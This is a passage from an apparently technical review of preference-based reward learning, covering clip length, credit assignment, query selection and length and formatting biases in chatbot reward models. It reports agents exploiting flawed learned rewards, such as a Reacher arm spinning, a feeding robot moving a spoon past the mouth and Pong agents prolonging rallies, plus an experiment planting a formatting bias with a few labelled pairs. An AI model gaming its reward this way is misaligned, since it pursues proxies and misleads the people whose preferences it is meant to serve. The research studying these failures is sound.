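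In further tests on three simulated robots, the researchers compared segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps with whole trajectories, keeping the total number of steps equal. On every robot, at least one of these segment lengths beat all three whole-trajectory methods in the longest episodes. On a swimming robot, the whole-trajectory methods got worse as episodes got longer, while the segment method improved.

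### Sentences instead of whole responses

*SP3O* also includes an experiment with text, in which each segment is a sentence. The researchers trained GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, to continue provocative prompts in a less toxic way. The preferences came from Detoxify, a program that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Two existing methods, Online DPO and P3O, learned from comparisons of complete continuations of up to 64 tokens. The segment method used the same amount of text but split it into sentences and paired them at random. A sentence was preferred if its toxicity score was at least 0.05 lower than that of the other sentence in the pair.

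For the same amount of change to the original model, the segment method left less toxicity than Online DPO and about as much as P3O. When the researchers lengthened the continuations to 128 and 256 tokens, the segment method reached low toxicity in fewer training steps, while the other two took longer. Longer continuations contain more sentences, so they gave the segment method more comparisons per training step.

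Short segments suit toxicity because an insult is usually visible within one sentence. A rater who sees only one short segment at a time would miss a contradiction between the first and last sentences of an answer. The experiment therefore supports short segments for qualities that a rater can judge from a single segment, which may not include coherence or sound argument.

Neither this experiment nor the bound deals directly with superficial cues. The bound concerns how accurately raters' answers measure a policy's value, and the method has no reward model that could learn a cue and then misjudge new behaviour. A cue can affect the results only through the rater. For example, a rater who expects a robot arm to succeed because it moves smoothly may guess wrongly about what happens next, and this mistake is part of $\nu$. A longer clip reduces the effect of such mistakes because the rater has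 to guess less of the outcome.

### One label for many steps

However, longer clips make it harder for a reward model to divide a clip's label among its steps, a problem called credit assignment. A five-step clip with a total reward of 1 could have earned 0.2 on each step, or 1 on a single step and 0 on the rest. Both divisions predict the same answer from the rater, but they would train an agent to behave differently.

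A cue that is present throughout a clip can benefit from this uncertainty. Suppose the chosen clip shows the cause of good behaviour on $p$ steps and a cue on $q$ steps, while the rejected clip shows neither. If the reward model gives them weights $a$ and $b$ per step, the difference in reward is

$$a\,p + b\,q$$

Fitting usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. If both weights start at zero and all the pairs look like this one, $a$ grows in proportion to $p$ and $b$ in proportion to $q$, so the cue's weight is always $q/p$ times the cause's weight.

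Suppose a robot's gripper closes on a cup at one step, while its arm moves smoothly at every step, so $p = 1$ and $q = L$. In one-step clips that show the grasp, both features get the same weight. In 10-step clips, smoothness gets ten times the weight of the grasp and accounts for 100/101, or about 99 percent, of the difference between the clips. This can happen even if the rater judged every pair correctly by the grasp alone.

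This doesn't happen with every cue. If the cause is present at every step, as speed is for a runner, the weights on the cue and the cause grow at the same rate whatever the clip length. If the cue appears only briefly while the cause lasts, longer clips increase the cause's weight relative to the cue's. Pairs in which the two vary separately can correct the weights at any length. The danger is greatest when a brief event determines success and the cue is present throughout the clip.

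Short clips also have a problem in that case, because most of them miss the grasp. A researcher who cuts clips at random may have to choose between many that leave out the cause and a few that show it along with other features.

### Learning from the whole clip

Taranovic and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from a distribution shift. A model learns to score whole segments, but training then uses its scores for individual steps, which nobody labelled.

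Their remedy is to keep using whole segments. The model gives each segment a total score $A$, and the policy learns to imitate recorded segments with weights proportional to $\exp(A/\lambda)$, where a smaller $\lambda$ makes the best segments dominate more. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a segment that scores 1 counts about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as much as one that scores 0. Every action in a segment gets the same weight, whereas in their comparison version each action gets a weight based on its own score.

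They tested both versions on ten robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button, with two kinds of scoring network. The labels came from a program that rated actions by how likely an expert policy was to take them.

| Comparisons | Network | Success, whole-segment weights | Success, single-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Simple | 78% | 67% |
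| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

They then varied segment length while keeping the total number of steps in the comparisons roughly equal, for example with 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments or 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments. The two versions are identical for one-step segments. As segments became longer, the single-step version got sharply worse, and most of the drop occurred by about 16 steps. The whole-segment version was much more stable.

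The pool contained 1,000 segments at every length, so it included more distinct steps when the segments were longer. A lack of varied behaviour therefore seems unlikely to have caused the drop.

Another test kept the labelled segments at 64 steps and varied the length of the pieces used to train the policy. A transformer first learned to score behaviour from 500 comparisons of the labelled segments. The policy's success rate then fell from 78.2 percent when it trained on 64-step pieces to 75.8 percent with 32 steps, 69.9 percent with 16 and 64.3 percent with 8. Since the labels were the same each time, the drop must come from how training used the scores.

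Whole-segment training only partly solved credit assignment. Taranovic and colleagues measured how closely each learned policy's ranking of behaviour matched the expert's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The whole-segment version scored only 0.22, compared with 0.05 for the single-step version.

The advantage also depends on the pool of segments. Each segment came from one of four policies, ranging from poor to good, so the quality of its actions was fairly consistent. If segments mixed good and bad actions at random, Taranovic and colleagues think single-step weights would probably work better, because giving every action the same weight would reward mistakes that happened to occur in a good segment.

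The program's labels also made one-step segments look better than they would with people. The program could judge an isolated action by consulting an expert policy, whereas Taranovic and colleagues think such short segments give people too little context for a reliable judgement. They also collected labels from ten people, who each compared 50 pairs on two tasks, but this part of the study did not compare segment lengths. Their method reached 86.0 percent success at opening a door, compared with 76.9 percent for the best alternative, but only 57.2 percent at pressing a button, compared with 55.2 percent.

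Imitating whole segments may limit the harm from superficial cues without removing the cues themselves. An arm that imitates the best segments will copy their smooth movement along with the grasp. But it is unlikely to exaggerate the cue, as the spinning arm in Reacher did, because it learns only from actions already in the pool.

### How much length alone can decide

These five experiments measured how well the agents performed, not which features their reward functions relied on. An agent can do better with longer clips because the reward model has seen more behaviour or because the labels reflect more of the consequences, even if the reward function relies on a superficial cue just as much. Similarly, the drop that Taranovic and colleagues found could come from scattered errors in the scores of individual steps rather than from one misleading feature.

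Tien et al. and Hwang et al. did measure reliance on superficial cues and found it in reward functions learned from whole trajectories, so longer segments alone can't guarantee a sound reward function.

Longer clips are most justified when shorter ones would end before the event that determines success, or when people can't tell what is happening in them. Beyond that, extra steps mainly add other features that could be mistaken for the reason people preferred a clip. A sensible length therefore depends on how long the important events last, so a number of steps that works for a runner may be wrong for a robot picking up a cup.

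Researchers could also show raters ten seconds of behaviour for context but ask them to judge only one of those seconds, so the label would apply to that second rather than the whole clip. In the closest evidence with human labels, Wu and colleagues' video generator improved more from second-by-second labels than from one label per pair of videos, although it had no separate reward model.

Even this arrangement can only divide up behaviour already in the pool. Cutting the Feeding robot's trajectories into longer or shorter clips would not have added the missing spoon movements behind the person's head.

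## Whether better query selection removes the cues

In the dishwashing example, the preferred clip shows more running water in 97 of every 100 pairs. The other three could reveal that running water is a superficial cue. A random sample of 100 pairs will contain about three of this kind, but a program that could recognise them could search 1,000 candidate pairs and send the rater about 30.

No program can directly identify the comparisons that would separate a cue from the real cause of a preference, because it would already have to know the cause. Query selection methods instead rely on indirect signs that a comparison would be informative, such as several reward models predicting different answers. Most tests of these methods use program-generated labels and measure how well the agent performs, not whether its reward function relies on a cue.

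### How the main methods choose pairs

Uniform sampling draws pairs at random. It needs no extra computation, but it reproduces whatever correlations the pool contains.

Disagreement sampling uses an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same task. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three. Each model predicts how likely the rater is to prefer the first clip in every candidate pair, and the program keeps the pairs whose predictions vary most. If the models disagree, the answers collected so far don't settle which clip is better. *UBP2* also uses the spread of the predictions, but adds their average to it when scoring a pair. Entropy sampling, a variant that needs less computation, uses one model and picks the pairs where its prediction is closest to 50 percent.

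Information gain also takes the rater's uncertainty into account. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, start with a range of possible reward weights $\omega$ and score each pair $Q$ by how much the rater's answer $q$ should narrow that range:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome has 0. The first term measures how hard the rater's answer is to predict with the current range of weights. The second measures how hard it would still be to predict if the weights were known, which is high when the rater can barely tell the clips apart.

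Suppose the rater cares only about plates or only about water, the program assigns each possibility a probability of 50 percent, and the rater picks the clip they favour 95 percent of the time.

| Pair | Uncertainty about the answer | Rater's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| More plates and more water v less of both | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
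| More plates v more water | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Information gain therefore selects the pair that separates the cue from the cause. Entropy sampling would rate the identical clips just as highly.

The fourth method draws pairs from the agent's most recent behaviour, regardless of the reward model's uncertainty. If the agent has started to exploit a cue, the rater will see it doing so.

### When every model has learned the same cue

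Disagreement sampling can find a cue only if the models disagree about it. In the original dishwashing pool, where every extra plate takes one extra litre, any weights for plates and water that add up to 1 fit equally well. Suppose the program considers a new pair in which clip A has one more clean plate than clip B but uses one litre less water. A rater who cares only about plates would choose A about 73 percent of the time.

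| Weights on plates and water in the three models | Predicted chance that the rater prefers A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) | 73%, 50%, 27% | 19 points |
| (0.10, 0.90), (0.15, 0.85), (0.05, 0.95) | 31%, 33%, 29% | 2 points |

In the first ensemble, the models resolve the ambiguity differently, so the pair gets a high score, and the rater's answers will show which model is right. In the second, all three models rely mainly on water and make nearly the same wrong prediction, so the program skips the pair and asks the rater about another.

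Training each model on a different random resample of the answers doesn't prevent this, because water and plates appear together in every resample. Models with the same design may also find the same feature easiest to learn. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, for example, ordinary image-based reward models mostly followed the colour of the cubes rather than their size.

Information gain has the same weakness. If the program starts by assigning a 99 percent probability to the rater wanting water, the expected gain from the third pair in the earlier table falls from 0.71 bits to about 0.04. An answer that contradicted this assumption would be very informative, but the program assigns it a low probability.

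Entropy sampling can sometimes select useful pairs by accident. If two clips have the same amount of water, a model that relies almost entirely on water predicts about a 50 percent chance that the rater will prefer either one, so entropy sampling will select such pairs. If one of the clips has more clean plates, the rater's answer shows that plates matter. But many of the selected pairs may also have the same number of clean plates, and the model learns little about plates from these.

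### Mixed results for disagreement sampling

Christiano and colleagues call their disagreement method "a crude approximation". In tests with 700 program-generated labels on the robotics tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games, it performed worse than random selection in some tasks. They suggest instead choosing pairs by the expected value of the information each pair provides, which is close to what information gain does.

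In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) got better results on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. They compared several selection methods over ten runs each, again with labels from a program. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random selection. Coverage sampling, which chooses pairs that differ as much as possible from each other, didn't beat random selection and took longer to compute.

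In one test, the simulated rater called a tie whenever two segments earned similar rewards. Disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other methods but still led to better walking. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs give the reward model a lot of information even when the rater sees no difference. A tie can be evidence against a cue, which is how Moya and colleagues use ties in training.

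Neither of these studies planted a cue or tested for one. Adikari and colleagues found a modest gain from picking uncertain pairs, but they did not plant or test for a cue either. Any improvement could therefore simply mean that the reward model learned the true causes faster.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the disappointing results. Reward models often disagree about behaviour that the agent no longer shows or never did. Comparing clips of such behaviour may improve the reward function overall but do little to help with what the agent is currently learning.

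In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square area to reach a goal. Both random and disagreement sampling mostly selected segments from places the current policy rarely visited. Choosing recent segments instead led to much faster learning.

### Collecting comparisons as the agent changes

Reward learning can go wrong when comparisons come only from early behaviour. Christiano and colleagues trained some agents to play Pong, in which a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, using reward functions fitted only to comparisons from the beginning of training. A program labelled the comparisons. Some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

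"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" explains that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changes during training. A beginner at Pong misses the ball often but rarely scores, so early clips probably showed many lost points and few wins. Keeping the ball in play would then predict nearly every choice between those clips, but it would not be enough to win.

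Hu and colleagues tested the opposite approach on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks and three robot-arm tasks. Their method chose pairs at random from the agent's most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. A program again supplied the labels. On all the legged-robot tasks, the method clearly outperformed two others that used disagreement sampling with the same number of comparisons.

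The full method also changed how the agent learned from its experience and created extra training segments by cutting shorter ones from the labelled segments. But separate tests showed that using recent pairs helped by itself. Results got worse when 20 or 50 percent of the pairs came from the agent's whole history instead.

The exact timing of comparisons seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues tried asking for the same number of comparisons in every round, more at the start, or more towards the end. They found that in most tasks, changing the schedule brought no large gain.

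New comparisons should also counteract superficial cues. Once the Reacher arm starts to spin, clips of spinning enter the pool, the rater rejects them, and the reward model learns not to rely on speed.

Tien and colleagues tested whether adding comparisons from the latest policy would fix the problem, and found that it remained. They first trained a reward model and a policy on their usual pool. They then took ten trajectories from the latest policy, had a program compare them with each other and with the original trajectories, and added these comparisons to the data. They trained the reward model and the policy a little further and repeated the process, for 50 rounds in all. The reward model still predicted held-out comparisons very well, but the policy still performed badly by the true standard.

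This result is surprising, because 500 new trajectories should have included many examples of whatever the agent was doing wrong. Tien and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and don't identify the cause. The agent may have replaced each rejected behaviour with another that exploited a different error. The Reacher reward function also rewarded force at one of the joints, for example, so penalising speed alone would not have fixed it. The further training in each round may also have been too short to undo what the reward model and the policy had already learned.

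The results from Hu and colleagues and Tien and colleagues are compatible. Hu and colleagues measured how quickly agents learned ordinary tasks, while Tien and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which reward learning fails. The learned reward may also be easy to correct in some of the walking and running tasks, as it was in HalfCheetah.

Comparing only recent behaviour may also make the reward function accurate around the current policy but leave it wrong elsewhere. Hu and colleagues accept this because the current agent benefits. However, McKinney and colleagues found that a new agent trained from scratch on such a reward can fail. The new agent may also find cues that the old one never exploited.

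### Cues planted in a grid world

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether query selection reduces a reward model's reliance on superficial cues. In three of the six Confusing Minigrid tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes still when it stops. Competent agents go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success. A reward model that relies on this cue will also reward an agent for stopping elsewhere.

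The other three tasks use position or colour as the cue. In one, an agent has to pick up a key. Most keys are yellow in training and most other objects aren't, but in the test both can be any colour.

The pool came from three versions of an agent: a nearly random one, an expert and one in between. Chen and colleagues limited poor trajectories to 10 percent of the pool, because real failures are costly and a real data set would contain few of them. Having so few also makes it harder to learn that still water isn't enough, since trajectories in which the agent stops in the wrong place are usually poor ones.

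Their own method combines information gain with ranking:

1. A program keeps a chain of trajectories in order from best to worst.
2. It picks the unranked trajectory whose place in the chain should reveal the most about the reward function.
3. The rater compares this trajectory with a few members of the chain until its place is clear. The reward model's own estimate narrows the search.
4. The program works out how the trajectory compares with all the others in the chain. If it is worse than the fifth, for example, it must also be worse than the first four.

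If the chain already holds 15 trajectories and there are no ties, four comparisons are enough to place the next one. Its position determines how it ranks against all 15, so the program gets 15 labels, 11 of them without asking the rater.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with random pairs and with the pairwise information gain of Bıyık and colleagues. On the easier tasks, every method could use 300 comparisons. The ranking method used half of them for random pairs and the rest to build the chain. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true reward over five runs.

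| Task | Cue | Random pairs | Pairwise information gain | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Still water | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 18.13 ± 2.15 |
| Random obstacles | Still water | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 11.78 ± 2.82 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 17.65 ± 1.97 |
| Lava, with a goal that moves | Usual position of the goal | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 7.21 ± 2.20 |
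| Fetching a key | Usual colour of the key | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 9.93 ± 2.47 | 11.52 ± 1.17 |
| Going to a door | Usual position of the door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.67 ± 0.53 |

Pairwise information gain did worse than random pairs on four of the six tasks, although the differences could easily be due to chance. Ranking had the highest average of the three methods on every task, but its advantage over random pairs was significant at the 5 percent level only in the lava task with a moving goal. The standard deviations are large because some runs learned the right goal and others learned to pursue the cue.

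In a further test with 25 runs per method, training failed six times with random pairs, six times with pairwise information gain, and twice with the full ranking method. It failed four times with ranking of randomly chosen trajectories, and three times with ranking of selected trajectories without the derived labels. The differences are too small to show which part of the method matters most, but choosing pairs by information gain without ranking did not reduce failures.

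The benefit may arise because the chain makes more use of rare trajectories. A trajectory in which the agent stops in the wrong place, with still water, may appear in only one random pair. Once placed near the bottom of the chain, it provides a comparison with every trajectory above it, including those in which the agent reached the goal.

Asking more questions also helped. Some runs still failed with 900 random pairs, and the results became as consistent as those from the ranking method only at 1,500 pairs, five times as many answers as ranking needed. Collecting more comparisons from the same pool could therefore remove the cue, but only because the pool contained some trajectories that separated the cue from the goal.

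Ranking may work less well with human raters. Chen and colleagues used labels with few errors and warn that their method may be sensitive to mistakes. If a rater's first answer puts a trajectory in the wrong half of the chain, many of the derived labels will be wrong.

### Similar clips are hard to judge

Two clips that differ in only one respect would be ideal for finding out whether that difference matters, but the rater may not see it if it is small. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be best, asking a person to compare 4.9 and 5.1 would rule out half the possibilities, but no one could answer reliably.

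Volume removal, an older selection method meant to rule out as many reward functions as possible, provably gives its highest score to a pair of identical trajectories. It still works in practice because the search for the best pair usually stops at a different pair.

Information gain avoids this problem. In one study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method. People found the information gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour. This is some of the best evidence for query selection with human labels.

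These tasks were simpler than Confusing Minigrid. The reward was a weighted sum of a few known features, so the program could track every plausible set of weights. The program also chose from 500,000 pairs created with random actions, rather than from a pool in which most agents were heading for the same goal.

Disagreement sampling tends to pick pairs that are hard to tell apart. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated rater that skips any pair whose segments earn similar rewards. Across four tasks, this rater could answer only 13 to 32 percent of the pairs chosen by disagreement, compared with 36 to 50 percent for a method without active selection. The disagreement method still performed better in the main experiments, as it did in the study by Lee and colleagues, although it also used several reward models instead of one.

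Mu and colleagues therefore train a program to map segments so that those the rater can easily tell apart are far from each other and those the rater can't distinguish are close together. The program then favours pairs at distances that have usually produced clear answers, and uses disagreement to choose among them. The simulated rater could answer 47 to 76 percent of these pairs.

They also tried the method with people, who gave 100 labels in each of three runs on a walking task:

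| | Disagreement sampling | Map of segments |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could judge | 53% | 63% |
| Labels that agreed with the true reward | 67% | 87% |
| True reward earned by the agent | 266 | 421 |

However, choosing the very clearest pairs lowered the success rate with the simulated rater from 77.5 to 61.3 percent at turning a dial and from 68.0 to 48.6 percent at sweeping an object into a hole. Mu and colleagues suspect that the selected pairs had become too similar to one another.

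Easy pairs can also fail to remove a cue. If one robot walks well and the other has fallen over, a rater can easily pick the better clip. But the walking robot is probably also faster, more upright and smoother, so the answer fits a reward for any of these features. A method that favours clear answers may even avoid the most important pairs, where one robot looks better but the other does the task better, because raters can find these harder to judge.

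Under the Bradley–Terry formula, subtle pairs require far more answers than obvious ones. If two clips differ by 0.1 in true reward, the rater chooses the better one only 52.5 percent of the time, and it takes about 1,600 answers before that preference differs from chance by two standard errors. If they differ by 3, the rater does so 95 percent of the time, and a handful of answers is enough.

### Pairs that separate the cue from the cause

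The clips in a good pair differ greatly in the suspected cause, and either match on the cue or differ on it in the opposite direction. The rater can then answer easily, and the answer has only one plausible explanation.

Bıyık and colleagues describe a way to favour pairs of clips that differ mainly in one feature. They subtract a penalty from each pair's information gain, and this penalty is low when the difference in one feature is much larger than the differences in all the others. If one clip shows five more clean plates than the other and the same amount of water, the penalty is low. If it also shows five more litres of water, the penalty is higher. They introduced the penalty to make questions easier to interpret, and tested it only with simulated users. It also requires a list of the relevant features, which a reward model that takes video as input doesn't have.

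Even a perfect selection method can't choose a pair that isn't in the pool. Some training methods try to make the pool more varied from the start. PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues used in their tests, first trains the agent to visit as many different states as possible, so that early comparisons don't all show aimless movement. But this variety may not include the behaviour that matters, just as the random actions in the Feeding pool mostly didn't.

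For the Feeding robot, a useful comparison would pair a clip in which the spoon stops at the mouth with one in which it continues past the mouth to the back of the head. Most people could judge this pair quickly from a side view, and the right answer would contradict a reward for moving the spoon further and further back. To get the second clip, someone has to think of the mistake and make the robot perform it, or wait for the agent to discover it and then show the result to a rater.

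## Whether the bias carries over to language models

A reward model for a chatbot usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Unlike many pairs of robot clips, both responses start from the same situation, so anything that depends only on the prompt, such as the question's difficulty, cancels out. A robot clip can also stop before the gripper closes, whereas a finished answer includes its ending, although its consequences for the reader may come later.

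The rater normally gives one label for the whole response, and the reward model gives the response one score instead of adding up scores for its steps. We can't tell from the label whether the rater liked the facts, the tone or a tidy list at the end.

Superficial cues can still correlate with response quality across the pool. The two responses in a pair may come from different models or from one model, which picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at a low temperature two responses from one model may hardly differ. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used pools that mix models. In UltraFeedback, four models answered each prompt and GPT-4 judged the answers. In LMSYS-Arena, users judged answers from more than 70 models. If the stronger model in a pair also writes longer answers with more headings,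 both its style and its accuracy will predict the label.

### Longer answers

The best-known cue in text is length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 30,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's HH data set, which covers helpful and harmless chatbot behaviour. People preferred the longer response in 58 percent of the test pairs. The table gives each reward model's accuracy before and after a correction for length.

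| | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | Gemma2-9B, ordinary | Gemma2-9B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response is longer | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Rejected response is longer | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

When people preferred the shorter response, the ordinary Gemma model agreed with them less than half the time. An earlier version of the paper, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), found a similar gap in a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also reports that the preferred response was longer in 58 percent of pairs, the rejected response was longer in 40 percent, and the two were equal in length in 2 percent. These figures imply that the ordinary Qwen model favoured the longer response in about 65 percent of the unequal pairs and Gemma in about 69 percent, compared with 59 percent for the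 human raters.

That pattern doesn't prove that the models learned the raters' preferences incorrectly, though it looks like exaggeration. If a coin lands heads 59 percent of the time, the best guess is heads every time. Similarly, a model with little evidence about which answer is better can reasonably pick the longer one, and it will then be more accurate when raters preferred the longer answer than when they preferred the shorter one.

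The figures also can't show where the cue came from. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to raters who favour long answers too much, but they concede that people may have good reasons to prefer detailed answers, which take more words. Raters who judged only by content would produce the same 58 percent if the better answers in the pool happened to be longer.

Zhao and colleagues measured how the bias varies with length by training a small network to predict the reward from a response's length alone. The predicted reward rose in nearly a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Some of the early rise may be justified, since a very short answer often leaves something out. If the flattening continues beyond the lengths in the pool, padding can raise a chatbot's reward only by a limited amount, whereas the Reacher arm could always increase its reward by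 spinning faster.

The correction retrains the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. GPT-4 compared responses chosen by the reward model with those of a baseline chatbot. When the Qwen reward model picked the best of eight responses, the correction raised the length-adjusted win rate from 68.3 to 72.6 percent. When the reward model labelled the data for training a chatbot, the correction cut the chatbot's average response length from 254 to 174 tokens and raised its length-adjusted win rate from 58.6 to 62.2 percent.

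### Changing the length but not the content

A more direct test is to rewrite a response at a different length and see whether the reward model changes its mind. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, did this with 50,000 pairs from a large collection of preference data. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, made two kinds of rewrite:

- To change only the length, it added or removed filler, repetition and roundabout phrasing.
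- To change only the content, it removed details or substituted information while keeping the length about the same.

These are called counterfactual responses because they represent what the response would have been if one feature had been different. In the two-feature example, comparing a response with its padded version isolates the cue ($\Delta x = 0$), and comparing it with its degraded version isolates the cause ($\Delta z = 0$).

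Kim and colleagues discarded the original labels and had a reward model score every pair again. They counted a pair as length-biased if the model's preference reversed in more than half of the comparisons with length-altered versions. Of 49,861 pairs, 23,651 (47 percent) were biased. They had selected only pairs whose preferred response was clearly longer, so this percentage isn't an estimate for preference data in general.

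A program rewrote the responses and a reward model judged them, so the 47 percent applies to the reward model, not to the people who gave the original labels. The model had certainly learned the cue, but this test can't show whether it learned it from the raters or from the pool.

The reward model was then retrained on the rewritten pairs, which included nearly 200,000 reversed preferences. The test used pairs from Chatbot Arena in which users had preferred a much shorter response. The original model scored the shorter response higher in only 24.9 percent of these pairs, and the retrained model did so in 49.3 percent. The retrained model no longer systematically favoured the longer response, but it still picked the one users preferred no more often than chance.

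Training a chatbot on the new reward nevertheless raised its length-adjusted win rate against another chatbot from 19.0 to 37.2 percent and made its responses 45 percent shorter on average. One weakness of the method is that the new labels follow the reward model's own reversed preferences, so no person confirmed that the newly preferred response was better once length was equal.

### Bold text and lists

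Formatting is an even easier cue to produce, because a chatbot can add bold text to any answer without improving it. In the LMSYS-Arena data, 7.6 percent of the responses that users preferred contained bold text, compared with 4.5 percent of those they rejected. For lists, the figures were 38.8 and 31.7 percent. In another dataset, judged by GPT-4, bold text appeared in 42.8 percent of preferred responses and 16.8 percent of rejected ones.

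Zhang and colleagues also built pairs that were identical except for one kind of formatting, with 200 pairs for each kind. GPT-4 chose the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time and the version with a list 75.8 percent of the time, so at least part of the bias in its labels comes from GPT-4 itself. People were not tested on these pairs. They might prefer formatted answers because they like the formatting or because better models format more, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

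The researchers tested how easily a model learns such a cue from preference labels. They removed every response with the relevant formatting from UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version was always labelled as preferred.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold text | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
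| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The labels introduced the cue here by design. At most about 500 pairs were enough, probably because nothing else in the data contradicted them. The added pairs differ only in formatting, so they affect only the cue's weight $b$, and they all move it in the same direction. Their effect is the opposite of that of the ties Moya and colleagues used. The same number of biased pairs might do less harm in a real data set, which would normally contain some formatted answers that lose.

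Training a chatbot on the biased reward made the formatting more common. The increase was larger when the chatbot kept generating new responses for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. Collecting fresh comparisons can expose a superficial cue, as the robot experiments suggested, but only if the source of the new labels doesn't share the bias. Here the new labels came from the biased reward model itself, including those for responses that exploited its bias.

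Deleting all responses with bold text or lists was a poor remedy. It removed 57 percent of the training pairs, and accuracy on a difficult set of chat comparisons fell from 71.4 to 64.4 percent. Training the reward model to score quality and formatting separately worked better. It reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0 to 50.5 percent and for lists from 92.5 to 53.0 percent, while accuracy on the same chat comparisons stayed about the same.

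### When a longer answer is better

Training a reward function to ignore a cue, such as length, does harm if the cue is part of what makes an answer good. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that some questions call for a long answer. A person who asks for a simple explanation may want plenty of detail, while one who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a sentence or two.

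In one study, two existing corrections for length lowered a reward model's accuracy on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 62.2 percent. Altering the training data reduced it to 59.1 percent, and ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model, reduced it to 57.9 percent. The study's own method, which lets the prompt determine how much length counts, reached 63.2 percent.

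The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the corrections removed good judgement or only the raters' bias, because both would help a model predict raters' choices. Bu and colleagues also report large drops in accuracy on "length-sensitive" data, but they sorted the pairs by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers rather than by what each question required. A model that relies less on length will almost inevitably lose accuracy on those pairs.

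The evidence from another data set is more persuasive. The link between people's ratings and answer length varied across questions about academia, cooking, baking and law, and the corrected reward model's reliance on length roughly followed this variation. A chatbot trained with this model won 37 percent of comparisons against one trained with the ordinary reward, lost 28 percent and tied the rest. But GPT-4o judged the answers without any adjustment for length, and the more strongly corrected chatbots wrote shorter answers, so any preference GPT-4o has for longer answers may have counted against them.

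### Choosing which answers to pair

The choice of which responses to pair can also change what a reward model learns. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and that response is paired with either the worst or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward function this produces. The cleanest case draws the rejected response independently of the chosen one. Let $F(y)$ be the fraction of the model's responses that are no better than response $y$. If no single response is very common, their result simplifies to

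$$\hat r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

With N = 4, the learned reward for a response better than 90 percent of the others is higher than the median response's by $3\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 1.76. With N = 2, the difference is 0.59. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate group of N, the reward becomes $(N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)}$, where $F(y)$ is the fraction of responses worse than $y$. This also spreads out the bad responses. Usually both responses come from the same group. There is then no exact formula, but the learned reward approaches these values as N grows.

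All these rewards rank responses correctly, given unlimited data and a judge who makes no mistakes. But their size depends on a response's rank within the pool, not on how much better it is than the others. If a correct proof and a flawed one are at the 90th and 88th percentiles, their rewards differ by only about 0.07 with N = 4. A small error in the learned reward, such as a slight bonus for length, could then reverse their order. Adding responses of intermediate quality to the pool would widen the difference.

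Increasing N widens these gaps, but it also concentrates the comparisons on extremes. Pukdee and colleagues measure the cost with a quantity they call connectivity. For two candidate reward functions $f$ and $g$, write $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ for the difference each assigns to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all choices of $f$ and $g$, of

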